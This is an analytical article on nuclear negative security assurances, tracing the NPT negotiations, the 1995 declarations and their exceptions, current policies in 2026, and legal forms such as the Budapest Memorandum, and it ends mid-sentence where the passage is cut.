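# Negative security assurances and conditional guarantees in verifiable restraint agreements

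## What a negative security assurance is

A negative security assurance is a promise by a party that holds a powerful weapon not to use it, or threaten to use it, against a party that has none. The promise is normally given in exchange for the other party's commitment to go without the weapon. Almost all practical experience of such promises is nuclear, and most of it concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev helped negotiate that treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively. In *Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1993), they wrote that states without nuclear weapons wanted two things in return for staying without them. The nuclear powers would promise never to attack or threaten them with nuclear weapons, and would help them if anyone else did. Bunn and Timerbaev thought this request plainly reasonable and observed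 that the nuclear powers had never fully accepted it.

The first half of that question is a request for a negative assurance, called "negative" because the giver promises not to do something. The second half is a request for a positive security assurance. *Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defines this as a pledge of immediate assistance to a non-nuclear state that suffers a nuclear attack or nuclear threat. The guarantor is the party that gives either promise, even if the promise falls well short of a guarantee, and the recipient is the party that receives it and does without the weapon.

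The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf wanted a broader definition that would also apply outside the nuclear field. His *Security Assurances* (2010) defines a security assurance as any attempt by one or more states to convince others that the senders will neither harm their security nor allow it to be harmed. The promise not to cause harm is a negative assurance, and the promise not to allow it is a positive one. The breadth is useful because recipients often fear an ordinary invasion. Knopf cites a study of Libya by Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, who found that pressure on Muammar Qaddafi to abandon his weapons programmes succeeded only because the United States also gave him a negative assurance about force in general, by reassuring him that it would not try to overthrow him.

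Knopf also revives an older sense of "assurance" from the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1966 that a threat works only if it comes with a promise. "One more step and I shoot" deters nobody who expects to be shot either way, so the speaker must also convey, "And if you stop I won't." A negative assurance to a state under pressure to disarm has the same structure, since the government that makes the promise is often the one that made the threat.

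### Guarantees, no-first-use pledges and non-aggression pacts

A security guarantee commits the guarantor to act, if necessary with its own armed forces. The usual example is Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* contrasts Article 5 with the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine assurances in connection with its surrender of the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil. The English text uses "assurances", while the equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean "guarantees". In January 1994, during talks on a predecessor agreement, American officials read a statement into the record that "guarantee" in those two languages carried only the weaker sense of the English "assurance".

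A no-first-use pledge is a promise to use nuclear weapons only after another state has used them. *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* recounts that India and China have given one, and that the Soviet Union did for a period. Such a pledge covers every state, nuclear-armed or not, and depends on who uses nuclear weapons first, whereas a negative assurance depends on which state receives it. A state that sincerely renounces first use has promised a non-nuclear state nearly everything it could ask for, because a state without nuclear weapons cannot use them first. But a state can give a negative assurance without renouncing first use. The United States gave one to non-nuclear states in 1978, when NATO strategy still allowed first use against an overwhelming conventional attack by the Soviet bloc.

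The parties to a non-aggression pact promise not to attack each other with any weapon. Germany and the Soviet Union signed one in August 1939, though neither had disarmed in return for the other's signature, and Germany broke it by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. The recipient of a negative security assurance, by contrast, has usually given something up or is about to.

Real documents mix these types. At an event on the Budapest Memorandum at Brookings (2014), a Washington think tank, one speaker said the three powers had promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to apply economic coercion. Most of these promises could appear in a non-aggression pact, but the three powers made them to a country that was disarming.

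### What inspectors can check

In a verifiable restraint agreement, a party agrees not to acquire or use some capability, and others can check that it complies. The forbidden thing has to be observable, like enriched uranium, a reactor or a warhead, and outsiders need enough access to find it in time to react. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks compliance.

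Verification under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an uneven record. Anadolu's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that the IAEA tightened its inspections after finding undeclared nuclear programmes in the 1990s. The treaty also leaves every state free to pursue civilian nuclear technology. Former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei called this an Achilles' heel, because the technical step from enriching uranium for civilian use to making material for a bomb is fairly small. These weaknesses are serious, but they concern establishing a fact, such as whether a state has a hidden enrichment plant, and better access improves the odds of finding out.

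The guarantor's promise cannot be verified in a comparable way. The guarantor keeps its weapons openly, so nobody doubts that it could break the promise. The recipient needs to know whether it will, and inspectors cannot check a decision that lies ten years ahead and may be made by a leader who has not yet taken office. Even present intentions are hard to judge. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) say it is extremely difficult to assess an adversary's nuclear intentions accurately, because governments tend to be ambiguous in what they say and do about nuclear weapons.

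*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) provides some evidence on how governments cope with this, drawn from reactions to the no-first-use pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. Adversaries seem to have believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly benign or when the pledging state's forces were incapable of a first strike against them. In the second case, the adversary was relying on capability, which it could observe, and the pledge added little. The study covers promises between adversaries, not promises to states that had disarmed, but a recipient with no nuclear weapons to retaliate with presumably has even more reason to be careful.

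A state's intentions can also change after others have read them correctly. Moscow advocated no first use until 1993 and then abandoned it, as the arms-control scholar Goldblat (2002) notes in *NPT and the Security of NNWS*. Inspectors with free access to every missile base in the country a few years earlier could hardly have foreseen the change.

Outsiders can watch how many weapons a guarantor keeps and what missions it assigns to them, and Knopf argues that cuts in both make a negative assurance more convincing. But this is only indirect evidence of the guarantor's intentions, and the guarantor can reverse the cuts. Inspectors may catch a cheating recipient years before it has a weapon, while the recipient may discover that the guarantor is cheating only when it is threatened or attacked. Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a party cannot make its promise believable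 because it will later gain by breaking it. A guarantor is likely to face this problem because nobody can inspect its intentions and its weapons remain in place.

### From the NPT talks to Resolution 984

Non-nuclear states raised the issue of security assurances before the NPT had a text. In 1965 eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva disarmament talks sponsored a General Assembly resolution that called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and they proposed such assurances as a way to achieve it. India was a leading advocate. China had invaded India in 1962 and become a nuclear power two years later. In early 1968 an Indian delegation visited the capitals of the nuclear powers to seek an explicit promise of help against a Chinese nuclear threat. It did not get one, and Bunn and Timerbaev count the refusal among India's reasons for not signing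 the treaty.

West Germany, Italy and Japan were more secure because alliances with the United States already protected them. West Germany and Italy still argued for a treaty of limited duration, on the ground that nobody could guarantee NATO would last for ever. They wanted protection for as long as they were obliged to go without nuclear weapons.

The same alliances blocked agreement on negative assurances. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had none on their territory. The United States kept warheads in West Germany, so it refused a clause that would have left the Soviet Union free to threaten that country until the warheads were removed. It was also reluctant to make an unqualified promise to the Soviet Union's non-nuclear allies, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional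 war in Europe went badly. Knopf sees a general tension between protecting allies with nuclear weapons and promising not to use them against other states, because looking more ready to use the weapons makes the promise less convincing.

The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, therefore gave the non-nuclear states only part of what they had asked for. They agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers agree not to pass the weapons on and, under Article VI, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All parties keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Goldblat finds nothing more specific in the text about the security of the non-nuclear states than a reference to the UN Charter's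 general rule against the threat or use of force.

The substitute was the UN Security Council's *Resolution 255*, adopted on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. In it the Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would oblige the Council and "above all its nuclear-weapon State permanent members" to act immediately under the Charter. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) to assist any NPT party that became a victim. The resolution contains no promise of non-use, so it is a positive assurance, and it is a weak one. Goldblat objects that UN members already had a duty to help a victim of aggression, whatever the weapon. Bunn and Timerbaev note that any of the four nuclear powers then on the Council could be expected to veto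 action against itself, which left Beijing, which did not yet hold China's seat, as the only realistic target.

Latin America did better, through a protocol to the 1967 treaty that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. All five nuclear powers eventually promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, though each attached its own understanding of the promise. The members had agreed to have no nuclear weapons themselves and to keep other countries' weapons off their territory, a condition close to the one Kosygin had wanted.

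Elsewhere, non-nuclear states had to wait until the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978, when each nuclear power made its own declaration. The American declaration covered non-nuclear states that had joined the NPT or accepted a comparable commitment, except any that attacked the United States or its allies alongside a nuclear power. The Soviet declaration repeated Kosygin's formula, and neither was legally binding.

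The next round of assurances came in 1995, when the nuclear powers needed the consent of the non-nuclear majority to extend the NPT indefinitely. A few days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984 (*Security assurances*, 1995). The Council acknowledged the "legitimate interest" of non-nuclear parties in receiving assurances, described help for a victim in more detail than it had in 1968, and took note "with appreciation" of five new declarations on non-use. Taking note of these declarations added no obligation to them. Goldblat saw no progress on negative assurances, and *Negative security assurances*, by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, classes the assurances in both resolutions as positive.

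The parties did extend the treaty indefinitely. In the Stockholm Initiative's *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025), thirteen governments credit negative assurances with easing that decision and with helping to bring states into the NPT. They may be right, but they were arguing for stronger assurances, and independent evidence is scarce. The statistical studies Knopf found in his 2010 review of the research examined defence pacts with nuclear powers and reported a modest and unstable effect on whether a state sought the bomb. None of these studies tried to measure the effect of negative assurances.

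### What a recipient has to ask

A government considering giving up a weapon in reliance on such a promise must first ask what the promise depends on. Kosygin's exclusion of states with foreign warheads on their soil is a scope condition, a clause that defines which parties and situations the assurance covers. In 2010 the United States limited its assurance to NPT parties "in compliance with their nuclear non-proliferation obligations". This is a compliance condition, meaning the assurance holds only while the recipient keeps its side of the agreement.

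At the Geneva disarmament conference in 2012, Algeria pointed out that a state can withdraw a unilateral declaration at any moment. This ability to withdraw is one kind of hedge, which is any wording, legal form or retained option that lets the guarantor escape its promise without openly breaking it.

Sequencing is a problem because one side has to act first. In 1993, with Soviet warheads still in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, Bunn and Timerbaev judged that neither country would join the NPT without assurances from the nuclear powers. But a guarantor in that position would prefer to have the warheads removed before it commits itself.

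The same questions now arise over advanced AI, where a state or company far ahead of the others might promise not to use its systems against those that hold back. In nuclear diplomacy, the Stockholm Initiative asked the nuclear powers in 2025 to clarify what emerging technologies mean for the assurances they have already given.

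## The conditions and exceptions written into the promise

On 5 and 6 April 1995, the five nuclear powers issued the declarations that Resolution 984 took note of. China's promise is unconditional. The other four governments consulted beforehand and made almost identical promises, including an exception for attacks that a non-nuclear state makes together with a nuclear one. The *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), a collection of treaty documents, prints the five texts next to their predecessors of 1978 and 1982, so a reader can see what each government added and removed.

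### The declarations of 1995, clause by clause

The United States, Russia, Britain and France promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the NPT. Under the association exception, the promise does not apply if such a state, "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon State", carries out or sustains "an invasion or any other attack" on the guarantor, its territory, its armed forces or other troops, its allies, or a state towards which it has a security commitment.

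The promise covers only the use of nuclear weapons. None of the four governments promised not to threaten their use. The attack that triggers the exception can be entirely conventional and can target troops stationed abroad. Each guarantor decides which states it has a security commitment towards, so it can widen the exception by taking on new commitments. The word "attack" is also unqualified, so it includes a counter-attack by the victim of an invasion. France's 1982 wording, "an act of aggression", would not normally include a state defending itself.

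The 1995 wording, "in association or alliance", has two possible readings. It may require the nuclear state to take part in the attack, or it may require only that the attacker have a nuclear ally, even one that stays out of the fighting. Earlier statements were clearer. The American exception of 1978 covered an attacker "allied to a nuclear-weapon State", whatever the ally did. Russia stated a similar exception in 1993 at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. According to the UN Secretariat's *Developments with regard to effective international arrangements to assure non-nuclear-weapon States* (1995), it covered any attacker that had an agreement of association with a nuclear power, or that acted together with one or with its support.

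Russia had changed its position more than the others. The Soviet promise of 1978 had no association exception. It kept Kosygin's condition that a state have no nuclear weapons on its territory, so it left out West Germany but protected a neutral country such as Sweden without qualification. By 1993 Russia had dropped the territory condition and added an association exception, and in 1995 it adopted the Western wording. These changes extended the promise to Germany but weakened it for Sweden.

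The Western powers tightened the membership requirement. In 1978 the American and British declarations mentioned other binding commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons alongside the NPT, but in 1995 both governments named only parties to the treaty. France first offered its assurance in 1978 to states in nuclear-free zones, under arrangements still to be negotiated. In 1982 it extended the offer to any state that had no nuclear weapons and had pledged not to seek them, but in 1995 it limited the promise to NPT parties. The French government found it natural for these states to benefit because they had made a formal commitment.

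Britain and the United States also attached compliance conditions. Britain said its assurance would not apply to a beneficiary "in material breach of its own non-proliferation obligations" under the NPT. The United States stated in an introductory paragraph of its declaration that parties must comply with their undertakings to be eligible for any benefits of the treaty, but left readers to infer that the assurance was one of those benefits. Neither France nor Russia included such a clause.

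Resolution 984 includes very little of this detail. The Security Council described the declarations only as assurances to non-nuclear parties to the NPT against the use of nuclear weapons, and reaffirmed in the preamble that all parties must comply fully with their obligations. It did not mention the association exception, so a government that read only the resolution would think four of the five promises were broader than they are.

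China's declaration contains a no-first-use pledge and a separate undertaking not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states or nuclear-weapon-free zones "at any time or under any circumstances". China added that the commitment "naturally applies" to NPT parties and to states with comparable obligations. These are only examples, so the commitment also covers a non-nuclear state outside the treaty.

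### What is in force at the end of 2026

No later agreement has replaced these unilateral texts. The draft agenda of the latest NPT review conference, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), still included security assurances under the resolutions of 1968 and 1995. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended in May without an agreed document. A guarantor's promise today therefore depends on its declaratory policy, which is its public account of when it would and would not use nuclear weapons.

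The Obama administration rewrote the US promise in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It dropped the association exception and promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT parties in compliance with their non-proliferation obligations. This wording moved the compliance condition from the introduction into the promise itself. The administration also reserved the right to adjust the assurance if the threat from biological weapons grew. The first Trump administration repeated the promise in its 2018 review and widened the reservation to non-nuclear technologies capable of a strategic attack. The Biden administration kept the promise in 2022 but left out the reservation.

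That was the last formal review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy, told senators that he did not plan another. He thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon has instead been working on a less formal "nuclear strategy review", which Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed on 5 August. They want more options for limited nuclear use, probably with new tactical weapons, but both confirmed that declaratory policy would not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) also reports this statement from Correll.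 The strategy was apparently still unfinished in late November, since two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, were urging the Pentagon to abandon it, according to Kommersant's *Senate Urges Pentagon to Drop Reliance on Tactical Nuclear Weapons*.

It is less clear which policy has not changed. If the baseline is the 2022 review, the American assurance has no reservation for other kinds of weapon. If it is the 2018 review that Colby praised, the reservation is back and extends well beyond biological weapons. Both reviews contain the promise to compliant NPT parties, so it is reasonable to treat it as still in force, but a recipient has to infer this. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw did not restate the assurance in the US disarmament statement to the review conference on 1 May 2026.

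In the United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), the government promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear NPT party, and it drops the association exception of 1995. The promise does not apply to a state "in material breach of their non-proliferation obligations". The 1995 version followed this phrase with "under the Treaty". The draft omits those words, so a serious violation of some other non-proliferation agreement might now be enough to lose the assurance. Britain reserves the right to review the assurance if chemical or biological weapons, or emerging technologies of comparable impact, make this necessary. The draft also defends deliberate ambiguity about when, how and on what scale Britain might use its weapons. The summary of the final version, *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, published in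 February 2026, announces no change in policy.

The United Kingdom told the 2022 review conference that it, France and the United States had reaffirmed their existing assurances that year. It is unclear whether France's assurance still includes the association exception. In a speech in February 2015, President François Hollande limited the assurance to NPT parties that respect their obligations on weapons of mass destruction and did not mention the exception, but France has not formally withdrawn its 1995 text. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered to extend French nuclear protection to other European countries. Nine had accepted, including Germany and Greece, according to *Nukes all around?* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. If the exception survives, each new commitment adds a state on whose behalf France could invoke it.

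Russia has kept the exception and reads it broadly. Its current doctrine is the revised "Fundamentals of State Policy" on nuclear deterrence, issued in November 2024. RAND's *Towards a new framework for nuclear deterrence in Europe* discusses how European experts received it. The doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the participation or support of a nuclear state as a joint attack by both, and aggression by one member of a military bloc as aggression by the whole bloc. "Support" is a much looser test than taking part in an attack, and could presumably include weapons, intelligence or training. The doctrine defines when Russia may consider nuclear use and does not expressly cancel the 1995 declaration, but it shows how Moscow would interpret the exception.

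In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated the country's unconditional promise and again called for a treaty that would commit all five powers to the same. According to the ministry, China protects no other country with its nuclear weapons and has never deployed them abroad. The absence of allies under its nuclear protection probably explains much of the difference between China's wording and that of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which wrote their exceptions partly to protect allies.

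### What each condition is for

These texts contain five types of condition. One is treaty membership, which limits the assurance to parties to the NPT and so gives states a reason to join the treaty and stay in it. This requirement now excludes very few states without nuclear weapons, though it still matters to a government that is thinking of leaving.

A compliance condition denies the promise's protection to a state that joins the treaty and then builds a bomb in secret. The British version excludes states in material breach, which in treaty law means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A late declaration or a dispute over an inspector's visa would not normally qualify. The American version requires a state to be "in compliance" and sets no such threshold, so read literally, any violation could suspend the promise. Neither government names a body that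 would decide whether a breach has occurred.

The association exception and the territory condition both came from the Cold War alliances. NATO planned to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and many of the attacking soldiers would have been Polish, Czechoslovak or East German. An unqualified promise to those three countries would have ruled out nuclear strikes on part of the invading force. The Soviet territory condition rewarded American allies that refused to host warheads and excluded the rest from the promise. The territory condition outlived the bloc system for a while. The UN Secretariat records that at the 1990 NPT review conference, Egypt proposed sanctions against any state that used nuclear weapons against an NPT party, but only if the victim had no nuclear weapons on its territory.

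The right to revise the promise is meant for non-nuclear weapons that could kill on the scale of nuclear ones. A guarantor that has given up its own chemical and biological weapons cannot respond to such an attack in kind and may want the option of a nuclear response. Britain's clause is broader than that purpose requires, because it reserves a right to review the whole assurance, not just to suspend it for the state whose biological weapons are a concern. A country with no biological programme could therefore lose the promise because of another country's programme.

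These conditions also differ in how much control the recipient has over them. The recipient can join the treaty, obey inspectors, refuse foreign warheads and refrain from attacking anyone, but it cannot control how the guarantor interprets "association" or "compliance", and it has no influence over the revision clause. Such a clause works as a hedge even if the guarantor wrote it in good faith.

### Four hard cases

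The table applies the texts to four situations. Each cell shows whether the guarantor's promise of non-use applies to the recipient.

| Recipient and guarantor | Texts of 1978 | Texts of 1994 and 1995 | Policy at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine facing Russia | Yes, once the Soviet warheads had left | Yes, unless it attacks Russia in association or alliance with a nuclear state | In doubt, because Russia counts a nuclear state's support as joint attack |
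| Iran facing the United States | Yes, unless it attacks with a nuclear-armed ally or partner | In doubt, because benefits depend on compliance | No, on the American view of Iran's compliance |
| NATO member hosting American warheads, facing Russia | No | Yes, until it joins an attack on Russia | As in 1995, but Russia attributes one member's aggression to the whole bloc |
| State accused of a breach but not found in one, facing Britain | Yes | Yes, unless Britain considers it in material breach | As in 1995, but the breach may concern obligations outside the NPT |

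The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, written specially for Ukraine, included the association exception. In it, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed their promise of non-use "in the case of Ukraine", except in response to an attack in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. France gave Ukraine a separate assurance with a similar exception, and China gave one with none. The exception may have seemed harmless at the time, since a Ukrainian attack on Russia was hard to imagine. After Russia invaded, Ukraine struck back at targets inside Russia with Western weapons and intelligence. Russia also claims several occupied Ukrainian regions as its own territory, so in its view even an attempt to recover them is an attack on Russia.

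Ukraine has good answers to this. It is defending itself, which the UN Charter allows, and the United Kingdom told the review conference in 2022 that the invasion itself violated the assurances of 1994. A state that has broken its promise not to use force should not be able to use the victim's resistance as an excuse. But this argument comes from general principles of law and fairness, not from the wording of the exception. The promise not to use nuclear weapons also does not cover threats to use them, although the memorandum's separate undertaking on force does.

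Under the American wording, the compliance condition excludes Iran from the assurance, even though Iran remains a party to the NPT. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and News Times' *US expresses regret on failure to get consensus in NPT Treaty* (2026) reports that the US State Department complained in May 2026 of Iran's "continued noncompliance" with its IAEA safeguards agreement. Even if Iran were covered, the American and Israeli air strikes on its nuclear sites would not have broken the assurance, which concerns only nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* points out that the United States based those strikes partly on accusations about Iran's compliance with the treaty. The charge that excludes Iran from the assurance therefore also served to justify a conventional attack.

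The position of allies that host nuclear weapons may soon matter to more countries. Digi24's *NATO 3.0, a Dangerous Gamble*, which summarises an analysis in *Foreign Policy*, counts six host countries in NATO and mentions reports that Washington is considering Poland and the Baltic states. Finland's parliament voted 125 to 61 in June 2026 to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons. According to Investor.bg's *NATO Will Modernise Its Nuclear Capabilities and Improve Planning*, anonymous sources denied any talks on stationing American weapons in more states and described such steps as preparation for moving warheads in a crisis. Finland would lose its protection under the Soviet formula of 1978 as soon as it hosted a warhead, but under the Russian text of 1995 only if it joined an attack. It would be unwise for Finland to rely on that distinction, because a base with nuclear weapons would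 be an obvious target in a war between Russia and NATO.

A state accused of non-compliance is in some ways the most awkward case, because nobody has established the facts. Under the British text, the promise still covers it unless Britain concludes that there is a material breach. Under the American text, the promise covers it only if it is in compliance, which the United States could deny based on its own intelligence. A recipient that wants to know whether it is covered would have to ask the guarantor, and the answer may depend on relations between the two at the time.

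All four recipients are inside China's assurance. This is of limited use to them, since none of them is mainly worried about China.

### The arguments for and against conditions

The nuclear powers have defended conditions mainly as a way to reward good conduct. If a state that cheats on the NPT keeps the same protection as one that obeys it, the assurance gives nobody a reason to obey. The United States, Britain and France took this position at the Conference on Disarmament in 1993. They rejected the view that a promise had to be unconditional to be effective, called their pledges firm commitments based on realistic considerations, and insisted on limiting the pledges to states that had renounced the nuclear option.

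This argument is fair for states that have little to fear from the guarantor. It is weaker for a state that already expects an attack, because losing the assurance confirms the fear that led it to consider a bomb. Alexandra Bell, who heads the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in the CNBC report that nobody knows whether the attacks on Iran have pushed it to decide on nuclear weapons, a decision it had not previously made. Air strikes are a far greater shock than a lapsed promise, but the incentive is similar. Defenders of the compliance condition can answer that a state regains the promise when it returns to compliance. That works only if the guarantor acknowledges the return, and a hostile guarantor has little reason to do so quickly.

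Conditions also preserve a deterrent against other weapons, and against conventional attacks that a guarantor or its allies could not defeat. This was a serious concern for NATO in 1978 and probably is for Russia today. But the threat is hard to believe. The Arms Control Association quotes Colby himself as worrying that a president faced with an all-out nuclear option would refuse to use it because the consequences would be "way out of proportion" to the dispute. He was arguing for smaller weapons in a conflict with China or Russia, but the doubt applies at least as much to a nuclear reply against a non-nuclear state. Smaller weapons might make that reply more believable, but they would also make the assurance less believable, even if declaratory policy did not change. Markey and Merkley object to them for a related reason: leaders may find low-yield warheads easier to use.

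Many non-nuclear states have objected that the exceptions remove protection from those who need it most. Uruguay qualifies under every text, but hardly anyone expects a nuclear attack on it. Iran and Ukraine have real reason to worry about a nuclear power, and their coverage is doubtful at best. At the Conference on Disarmament, the objecting governments asked for assurances "without qualification, not subject to divergent interpretation", and without limits of scope or duration. In September 1994 eleven states, among them Egypt, Mexico and Iran, proposed a protocol to the NPT containing one short pledge, that the nuclear powers would never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. If the nuclear powers had accepted it, the pledge would still cover Iran today.

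The nuclear powers defend their conditions as realistic. A government may sign an unconditional promise and ignore it when its army is losing, and a recipient might be better off with a narrower promise that the guarantor intends to keep. China's experience offers some support for this argument, because it suggests that dropping every condition does not by itself make a promise believable. China's no-first-use pledge has no exceptions, but Talmadge and colleagues found that it was among the pledges that did little by themselves to convince an adversary.

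The existing conditions could still be narrower. A guarantor that wants to deter joint attacks could write "aggression" where the 1995 texts have "attack", and require the nuclear partner to take part in the fighting. It could also restrict the revision clause to the state whose weapons caused the alarm. With each of these changes, the guarantor would keep the deterrent it says it needs and leave less room for self-serving interpretation. Britain and the United States went further and dropped the association exception altogether, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed and NATO no longer needed nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. Russia now faces an alliance with stronger conventional forces than its own, and it reads the exception more broadly than it used to.

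## How firmly the guarantor binds itself

A recipient that meets every condition in an assurance still needs to know how easily the guarantor can withdraw it, which depends partly on the assurance's legal form. The nuclear powers have used four forms so far, and many non-nuclear states have spent decades asking for a fifth, a general treaty.

| Form | Who can end it | Notice | Recipient's remedy |
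|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement, such as a posture review | The government of the day | None | Protest |
| Unilateral declaration, such as those of 1995 | The guarantor, though not arbitrarily if it meant to be bound | None stated | A court claim, if the declaration is binding and a court has jurisdiction |
| Political memorandum, such as Budapest | No exit clause, but a party can stop honouring it | None stated | Consultation |
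| Protocol to a nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty | The guarantor, by invoking its supreme interests | Three or twelve months | A claim for breach of treaty, if a court has jurisdiction |
| General treaty, so far only a proposal | Depends on the text; the NPT lets parties withdraw | Three months under the NPT | Depends on the text |

The American assurance now rests on posture reviews, which a president can replace without asking Congress or warning any recipient. Some promises are even less formal. *The nuclear pledge that costs nothing*, a September 2026 Lowy Institute essay by Tayyaba Khurshid, mentions claims that Washington was considering using nuclear weapons against Iran, and reports that Donald Trump scoffed at the idea when questioned. The United States considers Iran excluded from its formal assurance, so a remark like this may be the only assurance Iran has.

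### When a declaration becomes binding

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that these statements bound France and closed the cases because the two governments had got what they wanted.

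Under the Court's test, a statement binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound, which judges infer from the words and the circumstances. The statement can be spoken or written, and it binds the state even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return. But a court should read such statements narrowly, because they limit a state's freedom. The judges added that France had not kept the power to change its mind arbitrarily. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, advised that whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation, how far others have relied on the promise, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

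The declarations of 1995 were public, so they pass the first part of the test. The intention to be bound is harder to show. A recipient could argue that the nuclear powers wanted votes for the indefinite extension of the NPT, and that the non-nuclear states relied on the promises when they agreed to it. But in its 1986 ruling on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, an ICJ chamber found no reason to treat a president's statement as binding, because the two states could have signed an ordinary agreement and had not. The nuclear powers have had many chances to sign a treaty on assurances, and their refusal suggests that most of them did not mean to be bound.

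Even when a declaration is binding, a court needs jurisdiction to hear a dispute about it. Of the five nuclear powers, only Britain accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four also consent. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, while the cases against it were still open. New Zealand returned to the Court in 1995, when France resumed underground tests, but the Court dismissed its request because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

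### Protocols to the zone treaties

The nuclear powers give binding promises in one setting, nuclear-weapon-free zones, through protocols to treaties like the Latin American one of 1967. NTI counts 116 countries in these zones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France confirmed that the protocols they had ratified created legal obligations.

All five powers ratified the Latin American protocol. Russia, China, Britain and France have also ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. (NTI no longer updates its page, which omits the Russian ratifications for Africa in 2011 and Central Asia in 2015.) The United States has signed these three but ratified none. President Obama sent them to the Senate in 2011 and 2015, but it never voted. A signatory must not defeat the purpose of a treaty it intends to ratify, but this duty is much weaker than the promise itself.

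By mid-2025 no nuclear power had signed the protocol for the Southeast Asian zone. The zone includes its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which raised doubts about the movement of nuclear-armed ships and submarines. A signing planned for July 2012 fell through after France, Britain and Russia announced reservations and the Southeast Asian governments asked for time to study them.

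Reservations also weaken the protocols in force. Britain's statements on several of them repeat its 1995 exceptions for attacks in association with a nuclear power and for material breach. France reserved its right of self-defence. Russia added an association exception to the African protocol and refused to treat Diego Garcia, which hosts an American base, as part of the zone. When the United States signed the same protocol in 1996, an official explained that the protocol would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. A draft at the 2015 NPT review conference, according to NTI, encouraged states to withdraw such reservations by 2020, but the conference adopted no final document.

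A guarantor can also withdraw from the protocols if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice for Latin America and the South Pacific, and twelve months' for Africa. Because the guarantor makes this judgment itself, the recipient cannot stop it from leaving, but the recipient does get advance warning, which none of the looser forms offers.

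### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. The warheads were for 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. Russia had removed several thousand shorter-range weapons by May 1992.

Ukraine possessed the missiles but did not fully control them. Its troops guarded them and its government claimed a veto over their use, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had factories that built missiles and guidance systems, so it might in time have gained the ability to launch some of the arsenal. But it had no plant to produce or service warheads, which need regular maintenance, and trying to seize control would have set both Russia and the United States against it.

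The government in Kyiv used this position to bargain. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, while Washington helped to pay for the dismantling. Ukraine's parliament then approved accession to the NPT on condition that the country receive security guarantees in a signed document. That document was the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, in which the United States, Russia and Britain undertook to:

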